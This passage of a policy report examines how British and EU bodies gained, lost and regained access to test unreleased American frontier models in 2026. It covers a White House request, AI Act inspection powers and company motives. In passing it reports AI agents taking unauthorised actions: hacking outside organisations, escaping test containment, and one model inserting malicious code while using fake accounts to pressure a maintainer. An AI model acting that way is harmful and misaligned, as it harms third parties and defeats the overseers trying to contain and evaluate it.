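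News reports also differ on how forceful the White House was. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Stan and Reuters describe a request. "Request" is the safer word because the accounts cited here mention no order, letter or legal basis like those of June. A company could have refused a request without breaking the law, but it would have known what happened to Anthropic in June after Anthropic declined to pause a release.

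### Securing American systems first

The official explanation makes most sense for a model like Mythos 5.1, which can help attackers find software flaws and help defenders repair them. If American agencies get the model first, they can look for flaws in their own systems before anyone else can exploit them. An American official had given a similar reason for the export controls in June, so the administration did not invent it to justify this request.

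It also explains why the delay could outlast the American tests, since repairing the flaws that a model finds takes much longer than testing the model. Anthropic is unlikely to have released the model to American organisations before officials had finished testing it, so if the only purpose was to let Americans test first, AISI should have received it soon after 1 September.

But withholding the model from AISI would have protected American systems only a little. A few named British civil servants testing a model on a company's own servers are unlikely to use it for an attack, and Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to private organisations. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. He may be inclined to defend his old institute, but if he is right, theft from the companies'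 own computers is a greater danger than AISI's testing.

The security explanation also does not easily account for AISI's access to Astra. AISI tested Astra in the same week that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1, even though OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability. American officials may have finished their work on Astra earlier, or the White House may have made its request only after AISI had the model. Either would reconcile the two cases, but there is no public evidence for either.

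The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to check because the administration has kept its testing framework secret. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This supports the claim that officials already controlled early access, but it does not show that they had applied the rule to AISI, which had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June.

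"Because they're American companies" is also a different kind of reason from cybersecurity. It implies that the United States should go first regardless of what the model can do or how careful the foreign tester is. The Bletchley Park testing statement gave this view some support, but it also encouraged governments to work together on tests and contained no request that companies withhold models from their existing testers.

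### Caution at Anthropic

Anthropic had strong reasons to avoid another dispute with Washington. In June it had lost two new products in one evening. By September it was running one of its access schemes in partnership with the government and needed officials' cooperation to offer Mythos 5.1 more widely. Even a polite request would have influenced the company, and it might have left AISI out without being asked.

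There is less evidence of a purely commercial motive. AISI's work helps companies by finding flaws they can fix, and OpenAI gave AISI its main rival model the same week. Skipping a test might have saved Anthropic some time, but a wish to move fast or guard trade secrets does not explain why the company let American organisations examine the model while only the British testers missed out.

Anthropic's caution is therefore compatible with the White House request as an explanation. It helps to explain why the company complied, or anticipated what officials wanted. A company with no fear of export controls might have given AISI the model and argued about it afterwards.

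### Doubts about AISI

AISI's July incident, which the institute disclosed in early August, may not explain the reversal, despite the timing. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken most of the unauthorised actions, so the company had good reason to be careful with its successor. But on 1 September, the day Mythos 5.1 came out, Kobie (2026) reported in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that the company had resumed testing under new security rules. AISI announced its own improvements on 1 October, ten days before the Telegraph reported the reversal.

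But no official or company has given this as the reason. The senior American official could have cited the incident to justify the request, but instead talked about where the companies are based. Anthropic's new rules applied to outside testers in general, so they do not explain why similar American organisations got the model when AISI did not. OpenAI's models had also overstepped in AISI's test, yet AISI still tested Astra.

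According to Kobie, Anthropic blamed recent events partly on misalignment, meaning that its models had not acted as their developers intended, and not only on poor test security. AISI (2026) took the same view in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a piece of software and had created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI wrote that test environments must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves, but it also wanted to know why Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Anthropic analysed the same behaviour separately.

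The incident may have made it easier for officials or Anthropic to leave AISI out, and harder for Britain to object. On the public evidence, the White House's wish to have American models first better explains the request, and Anthropic's experience in June best explains the company's caution.

### How Britain got its access back

Britain had little legal leverage because no statute required the companies to show AISI anything. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), also based on the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without trouble from the administration. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

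Narayan confirmed the outcome the next day. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan credited a recent meeting hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Narayan also said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep the access. He did not say what, if anything, Britain had offered in return, and neither government has published the terms.

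Without the terms, it is unclear whether the White House has dropped its demand to go first or still expects American officials to test each model first, with a promise not to keep Britain waiting long. AISI could say in either case that it had access before release, but it could start whenever a company was ready only if the White House had dropped the demand.

It is also unclear which companies the request covered. Politico named OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Butcher, the Telegraph reported that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well. The White House may have asked more companies than Politico knew about, or the Telegraph may have listed AISI's main partners without checking which had held anything back. The official's reasoning would have been harder to apply to Google DeepMind, which has an American owner and a London head office.

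Reuters saw the reversal as a softening of the American stance on international AI safety, but the administration was becoming stricter at home in the same period. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Letting a trusted ally test models is compatible with supervising the companies more closely, and Washington may have decided that keeping AISI out gained it too little.

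### Britain's precautions

Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A month later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted.

The minister had begun to put more weight on defence while the hold was in force. He argued in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026), published on 28 September, that the risks had grown and that testing alone was not enough. On 12 October he set up a task force to protect government computers, after two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Butcher reported that the minister also planned to tighten the rules under which operators of critical infrastructure report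 AI-related security breaches. These measures can help even if Washington withdraws its permission again, though the task force will still need capable models.

In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI to the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but those laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills. Narayan used the example to argue that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws.

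Unlike a factory inspector, who could enter a working mill without the owner's consent, AISI needs a company's consent and, as September showed, may need Washington's too. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but on the same day AISI repeated that it did not want to impose requirements on frontier developers. A British law would still leave an American company with conflicting obligations if Washington forbade what the law required.

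Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI do more work that does not depend on early access. It could help British testing firms to meet common standards and advise the government on which of them to use for critical infrastructure. It could also study how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. People at several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, its free testing software. This work would make AISI useful during another hold, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model could do.

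### AISI's access since October

On 9 November, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model, in its first large release after the reversal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Narayan's assurance came before both releases, so it cannot show that AISI tested these models. The accounts cited here establish that the companies were again free to share models with Britain, but not which of these models AISI received, in what version or for how long.

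Those details matter more than the general permission. An AISI team that gets a model two days before launch, with all its safeguards on, has early access in the sense Narayan described but can learn very little. A dated account from AISI or a developer of what access the testers had and what they found would be good evidence that the earlier practice had actually resumed.

### The cryptography briefing

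In December Britain learned about a discovery by unreleased American models through an announcement by the companies. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

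The American government then briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. The agency said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

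In this case the information went from the companies to Washington and then to London, with no known role for AISI. This helped Britain, because officials learned of a particular danger and could start planning how to protect their own systems. AISI would probably not have found the same weaknesses in a week or two of testing, since it would have had to ask the right mathematical question and give the model enough computing power to answer it.

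Sharing the finding also benefited the United States. The two countries' agencies regularly exchange secret information, so a weakness in encryption they both use can expose American messages held on British computers. The United States had less to gain in September from letting AISI test a new American product, especially if the testers might find something embarrassing.

A briefing is also a poor substitute for testing because British officials hear only the results that American companies report and American officials choose to pass on. They cannot use a briefing to look for dangers that nobody in the United States has noticed, or to check whether a company's safeguards work. The British agency judged the discovery valid, which suggests that it received some technical detail, but whether the agency could examine the models or repeat the work is not publicly known.

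The companies made their discovery with unreleased models, and AISI had written in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during AI development. A test shortly before launch may come too late for such risks, even if Washington does not object to it. To learn of them in time, Britain would need access to models during development, or the American government would have to tell it what the companies had found.

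## The European Union: access by legal right

Britain regained early access in October 2026 by lobbying the White House. The European Union has a stronger legal claim. Under its 2024 AI Act, it can order a developer to open a model to inspection and fine the company if it refuses. It has held this power since 2 August 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that it had used it. An EU agency tested American models that year, but it got access to them through voluntary offers.

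### Who has to comply

The rules cover all general-purpose AI models, not only frontier models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, applies them to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models based on, for example, their capabilities or number of users.

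Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These duties began in August 2025, and developers have longer to comply for models that were on the market before then, according to a law firm's guide, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

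### From a request for documents to an inspection

The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office, and its powers become more intrusive in stages:

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request a company's documentation and other information | When it needs them to check that the company is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through appointed experts | When the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
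| 93 | Request safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate; for safeguards, after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the company | When the company has broken the rules or refused a request, intentionally or through negligence |

The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request for information to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

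The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for an evaluation: faults in the company's documents or a suspected systemic risk. A suspected systemic risk is enough on its own, and the most obvious trigger is an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates.

Article 92 mentions only source code and APIs (interfaces through which software sends a model questions) by name. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, also lets the Commission request the weights, access to the computers that host the model, the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" as it runs, and everything the company's own employees can access. This amounts to white-box access. However, the access must suit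 the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not routinely demand the weights.

The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the Commission's testers' activity, as far as confidentiality requires. British officials had to negotiate for the same thing in 2023. The incident at AISI in July 2026 showed why someone needs to monitor a test of a dangerous model as it happens. If the Commission has the developer's logs turned off, it will have to do that monitoring itself.

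The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must first consider their ties to developers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and the company may object to the choice. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. These rules protect the evaluation's independence but could leave few candidates, because testing organisations such as Apollo Research gained much of their experience by working with developers.

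A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for every offence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

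Unlike AISI, the Commission can order interim measures before a case ends if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and the company appears to have broken the Act. These measures may include keeping a model off the market.

AISI has usually seen models before release, but the Commission's right to do so is less certain. Article 92 does not mention unreleased models, and the Act exempts most research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's right to access is strongest once a model is on sale in Europe.

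### What the code of practice asks for

Testing before release depends more on the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they are complying with the Act. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also agree to give independent external evaluators appropriate access to the model, appropriate information about it and enough time. They are exempt in some cases, such as when they have searched for a qualified evaluator without success. The company picks the evaluator, which may be a private organisation, so the code does not guarantee that the AI Office or any other public body can test the model.

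The code does not define "appropriate" access in practical terms. According to Charnock and colleagues, it can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They match these phrases to their own three access levels, from black-box to white-box, but this is not an official reading. A company could therefore say it had given appropriate access whether it only let evaluators send questions to a model or opened up the model's internals.

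One argument for leaving the word undefined is that a definition based on the limited access evaluators had in 2025 might have capped later access, while an open standard can rise as methods improve. But until the AI Office decides some cases, each company in effect sets its own standard.

Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code. Meta refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission replied that companies that do not sign must still obey the law, and that they can expect more requests for information and will have to explain their compliance in more detail.

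### How an EU agency got Mythos 5 and Astra

The EU first sought access to Anthropic's Mythos before it had any power to require it. On 6 May 2026 Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. The company had declined to attend the hearing, citing short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, promised that once the enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access" (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). That month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get the model.

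OpenAI was quicker to cooperate. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led its side of the talks, wrote to the Commission in May to offer a new model that could find weaknesses in software. He said the company wanted to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA was to join Project Glasswing and would be the first EU body with access to the model. The EU first had to arrange a secure way to use it. The two sides also still had to agree on the conditions, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

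They were apparently still negotiating when the American export order of 12 June stopped foreign access. TNW reported that the order cut ENISA off, but an ENISA official had said earlier that month that the agency had no active access, so the order probably delayed ENISA's access rather than interrupting a test.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). ENISA had received Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic first announced the model.

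Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA could use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also withheld from AISI. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which configuration ENISA received. An agency that uses a model to find security holes in European computer systems will learn something about the model's abilities, but a full safety evaluation would also cover areas such as biological risks and the model's own behaviour.

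ENISA's access does not seem to have resulted from enforcement of the AI Act, although The Next Web presented it as an early example of the Act at work. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company. The AI Office, which is separate from ENISA, is not publicly known to have demanded access to either model under Article 92. The approaching start of the Commission's powers may still have influenced Anthropic, since the Commission had said in May that it would use them if necessary. The Commission has not said whether this made a difference.

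The EU caused some of the delay because it had no secure arrangement in place for handling such a model. The Commission is now working with ENISA on a plan for structured access to advanced models. The plan includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which should leave less to negotiate next time.

### Questions about the agents that escaped

The Commission has made more use of its power to request information. In late August it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory step under the new powers, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With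 AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies faced questions about the incidents. The Commission was in talks with them by 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen did not publicly name the companies. She said the Commission was asking developers about external evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*,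 2026).

In July, a company could give the AI Office inadequate documents without penalty, but it now risks a fine for incomplete or misleading answers. Inadequate answers would also give the AI Office grounds to run its own evaluation of the model.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises the report, proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, and the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

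Fines are unlikely to follow soon. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened cases under that law against X and others within months, but none led to a fine in the first year.

### The research exemption

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish these incidents, because they happened during tests. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. This exemption includes work on commercial products, according to one of the recitals (the explanatory passages at the start of the law) in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. A company testing an unreleased model can therefore argue that the Act did not yet apply.

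People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's other provisions give this view some support. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from Apollo Research, points out that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. That duty would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

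The two rules can be compatible if the Act leaves a company free to run tests but, once it sells the model in Europe, holds it responsible for having assessed the risks properly beforehand. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 was one of four Anthropic models that reached the open internet during badly configured tests. On this reading, the exemption would be a weak defence for any of them already on sale in the EU at the time, and a much stronger one for any that no customer yet had.

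The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent loose on the internet was being tested in them. The companies would have a good answer. The Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and the companies had meant to keep their agents contained. No court has ruled on any of these arguments.

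### Models that Europeans cannot buy

A developer can avoid most of the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. For example, the Commission would have struggled to claim a right to inspect Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations had it, even though attackers anywhere could use such a model against European computers.

The AI Act does not mention models that a company uses only internally, whereas California's law on frontier models expressly covers the risks of internal use. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act applies to such models and finds arguments on both sides. An AI system counts as "put into service" when its developer first supplies it for its own use in the EU, so the Act might apply if a company's European staff used an unreleased model at work. It might also apply if a system abroad produced results that people used in the EU.

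The European Commission's guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), leaves some room for this reading. It generally treats a model as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system that is on the market or in service. The exception for models used in purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer cannot rely on it. The Commission would still have to show that the system was in use in the EU.

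Pistillo proposes that the Act should apply from the moment a company starts using a model internally, unless it developed and uses the model solely for scientific research. Testing before then would remain exempt. The Act would then cover a model that writes a company's software or handles its legal work. A model used only to help develop the next model would be harder to classify, since the company could call this scientific research. This use raises some of the greatest concern, because people may find it harder to understand and control models designed by other models.

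### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in mid-2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures to the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web reported that the team that began enforcement had 36 people. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than twice as many technical staff as the safety unit.

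The safety unit may be large enough to study documents and commission an evaluation, but it would struggle to test every major model as it comes out. LaCasse reported in May that officials in the AI Office had complained of too few staff and too little authority within the Commission. Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can make up for some of the shortage, but the Commission still needs staff who can decide what to test and judge the results.

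### If Washington forbids what Brussels demands

The Commission has not yet publicly demanded access to a model that the American government was withholding from foreigners. When Washington restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, the Commission did not yet have the power to demand access. It had that power by September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but the model was probably not on the EU market.

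A direct conflict could still arise if the Commission asked for the weights of a model sold in Europe and the American government forbade the company to show them to any foreigner. The company would risk a fine if it refused, because Article 92 contains no exception for a company whose home government objects, and criminal penalties in the United States if it complied. The Commission must consider the gravity of an offence and keep any fine proportionate, so it might reduce the fine for a company that had no lawful way to obey. It could also restrict the model's sale in Europe, which would protect the public from an uninspected product but would not help officials learn what the model could do.

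The Commission might avoid the problem by appointing American experts to test the model in the United States. The implementing regulation's rules on experts do not mention nationality, and an order like the one in June would not bar American citizens from using the model. But the experts' report would still go to a foreign authority, and the US government could object to that too, especially if the report contained technical details of the model. The dispute could spread beyond AI, because the United States increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue. The Commission would then have to weigh access to one model against possible harm to other European industries.

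## What decides whether a company lets an outside government in

By early December 2026 the European Commission had a legal right to inspect frontier models but had not publicly used it. Britain had no such right, yet it had tested more American models before release than any other outside government is known to have. Legal power therefore does not fully explain which governments get access. Companies also consider what their home government wants, how a tester can help them, and how much time, staff and risk testing involves.

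### Seven cases side by side

Outside governments have had very different results with the same few American companies:

| Episode | Home government's position | Legal duty to give access | What the tester offered | Time before launch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, early 2024 | No known objection | None | A new team with little record | Not published | Google gave early access; Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reportedly did not |
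| Britain, late 2024 to August 2026 | Supportive at first, with joint tests | None | Skilled attacks on safeguards, classified knowledge | From less than a week to about three months | Regular early access to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Ban on all foreign users of two Anthropic models | None; American law forbade access | The same | AISI had finished its tests before launch | AISI almost certainly lost both models, and had Mythos 5 again by 25 July |
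| September 2026 | Request that American officials test first | None | The same, but with the riskiest cyber tests paused | None for Mythos 5.1; Astra in its release week | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1; OpenAI shared Astra |
| Britain after October 2026 | Request withdrawn on unpublished terms | None | The same, with more secure test environments | Not published | AISI tested Mythos 5.2 |
| European Union | June order delayed access; no other known objection | AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Defence of European computer systems | None known | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 and Astra through voluntary offers |
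| Other institutes | June order cut off South Korean users | None | Knowledge of local languages and systems | None known | No public record of a test of an American model before release |

### Washington's consent

Each time Washington is known to have objected, at least one company shut out a foreign tester. In June Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed, but it still appears to have complied in September, when the White House cited no legal power. Companies evidently consider what the government might do next.

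OpenAI gave AISI its Astra model in early September, which may be an exception unless the White House made its request later. ENISA also had Astra within about a week of its release. Both cases suggest Washington wanted access first and was willing to let allies have it soon afterwards.

However, American consent has not been enough to get a government access. In early 2024, most companies reportedly gave Britain no access to models before release, though nobody is known to have objected to it. There is also no sign that Washington was keeping models from the Japanese or Canadian institutes before June 2026, yet neither institute is publicly known to have tested one before release.

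### Legal duties and market access

Only the EU could have legally required access in any of these cases. It has formally requested only information, so the cases cannot show how a company would respond to a demand for access to a model.

A company can avoid most of the EU's rules by not selling a model there, but Anthropic may not have kept Mythos 5.1 off the EU market. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved users and released Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for general use. If Europeans could buy Fable 5.1, the Commission could have argued that the underlying model was on the EU market and asked to examine it without those safeguards. Anthropic could have replied that the Commission was entitled to see only the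 product on sale, but nobody has tested either argument.

The best evidence that law changes a company's behaviour comes from the United States, where Anthropic disabled two new products on the evening it received the June order. A company that had to choose between a European fine and criminal prosecution at home would probably risk the fine.

### Expertise and how testers acquire it

Companies can hire biologists and hackers, but they do not normally see secret intelligence about the weapons that hostile states and terrorists are trying to build. AISI considers this knowledge a state tester's special contribution. It also tries to avoid repeating others' work.

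The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) expertise and funding help explain why companies work with it and not with most other institutes. According to Stan, Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. But some of its expertise comes from its access. In February 2024, three months after its launch, AISI announced that it had begun testing models before release. It had few results to show companies then, and it has since improved by practising on their unreleased models, which institutes without that access cannot do.

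AISI's expertise did not prevent the September refusal, and such expertise is less rare than it was. The US government has its own classified knowledge and now runs its own tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also mention growing competition from American non-profits. One of them, METR (2026), assessed how far Mythos 5.2 could speed up AI research. METR was not paid for this work, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before publication. A company that wants an independent opinion can therefore get one without involving a foreign government, at least on subjects that do not require state secrets.

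### Leaks, launch dates and the number of testers

Charnock and colleagues describe several ways a tester could harm a company. A tester might leak a method for getting around the company's filters, or use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Someone who tests models for several companies could accidentally pass one company's technical ideas to another.

These fears better explain how much access companies give than which governments get it. Companies refused to give Britain their weights in 2023 but later provided versions of models that had not been trained to refuse requests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A company with weaker security than that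 might reasonably worry about another party holding its weights, but it could hardly argue that keeping foreign testers away would make them safe.

Launch schedules mainly affect how long a test lasts. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but months with OpenAI's safeguards. Scheduling is probably not why AISI didn't test Mythos 5.1, because METR had time to examine it.

The number of testers matters more for the other institutes. The international network has ten members. If each tested a model in turn and took the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as adequate for most evaluations, testing would take 200 business days, or 40 weeks. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in five months. The institutes could test at the same time, but the company would then have to support ten teams at once. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have enough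 staff experienced in setting up secure access. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards, so the parties have less to negotiate.

This burden gives a company good reason to work with one or two capable institutes and decline the rest. It does not explain the September refusal, because Anthropic already had a routine for working with AISI.

### Reputation

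A company can use an outside test to reassure its customers, and a refusal can embarrass it. In 2025, after British parliamentarians complained about its secrecy, Google confirmed that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5. In 2024 Politico reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had not submitted models for testing, and both did so later that year. The criticism may have helped, but both companies were already negotiating with AISI and were about to sign agreements with the American institute.

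Testing can also damage a company's reputation, but fear of embarrassment does not seem to decide whether companies cooperate. AISI's August 2026 report on unauthorised actions by AI agents during its tests named Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI gave AISI its next major model a month later. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 but continued to investigate the incident, and it published its analysis in October, on the same day as AISI's.

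Expertise, the burden of testing and reputation seem to influence which governments a company chooses to work with. The company's home government can overrule that choice, as it did in June, or discourage the company from acting on it, as it apparently did in September.

### Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2

The closest comparison available involves one company and one tester over five months:

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
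|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2026 | 9 June | 1 September | 9 November |
| AISI test before release | Yes | No | Almost certainly |
| White House | No known objection to AISI's early test | Asked companies to wait; date of request unknown | Had withdrawn the request by 11 October |
| British power to demand access | None | None | None |
| Security of AISI's tests | No incident yet disclosed | Serious incident disclosed four weeks earlier | New protections announced on 1 October |

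The evidence that AISI tested Mythos 5.2 comes from *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card for the model. The card has a section on AISI's testing. Anthropic published the card with the model, so AISI must have had access before release unless Anthropic added the section later. The section is in its alignment chapter, which suggests that AISI studied the model's behavior, though it may have run other tests too.

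Anthropic let AISI in at the first and third launches but not at the second, in September. Factors that were the same at all three launches cannot explain the difference. These include Britain's lack of legal power over Anthropic, AISI's specialist knowledge and the number of national institutes. Something particular to September therefore seems to have kept AISI out, though the constant factors may still explain why Anthropic worked with AISI in the first place.

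But several things were different in September. The White House wanted American officials to test first, and Anthropic had already been through the June order. AISI had disclosed a containment failure and had not yet announced its improvements. In the September system card, Anthropic wrote that the new release had the strongest cyber capabilities of any of its models so far. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests.

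Capability alone is an unlikely explanation, because AISI got Mythos 5.2, which was more capable than Mythos 5.1. The White House request and AISI's security problems are harder to separate, because both arose before or around the launch of Mythos 5.1 and both had eased by mid-October. OpenAI released Astra to AISI, which is some evidence against the security explanation, but OpenAI's model had taken far fewer of the unauthorised actions, so OpenAI had less reason for concern than Anthropic.

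The most useful missing fact is the date AISI received Mythos 5.2. METR's observations are dated 23 September, the day before Politico reported the White House request, so a version suitable for outside testing existed by then. If AISI also had it by then, Anthropic either had an exemption or was not following the request. If AISI received it only after the reversal in October, the request becomes the more likely explanation for AISI's lack of access in September.

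The comparison can also exaggerate what AISI lost, because AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer from 1 September, though with the usual limits of testing after release.

### How far the evidence goes

Seven episodes are too few to rank the factors firmly, and they are not independent. What happened to Anthropic in June probably influenced its behaviour in September. The US government is also the home government in every case, so the episodes don't show what Mistral would do if France objected to a British test, or how a Chinese developer would respond to Beijing.

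The public record is also selective, because journalists learn about access mainly when somebody complains or a company wants credit for it. An institute may have tested a model under a confidentiality agreement, or been privately refused access, without outsiders knowing. Reports on the reasons for a decision mostly cite anonymous officials and note that the company declined to comment.

The best-supported conclusion is that, since June 2026, an American objection has been enough to interrupt a British test even when AISI had a good record with the company. The evidence does not show that Washington's consent is the only thing that matters, or that a company would always comply with an informal request.

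### Whether the home government should test first

The United States has a good case for testing American models before other governments do. It can order an American company to withdraw a model, as it did in June, and it has the most direct responsibility for keeping the company's computers secure. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, each additional person with a less protected version adds some risk while defenders are still repairing their systems.

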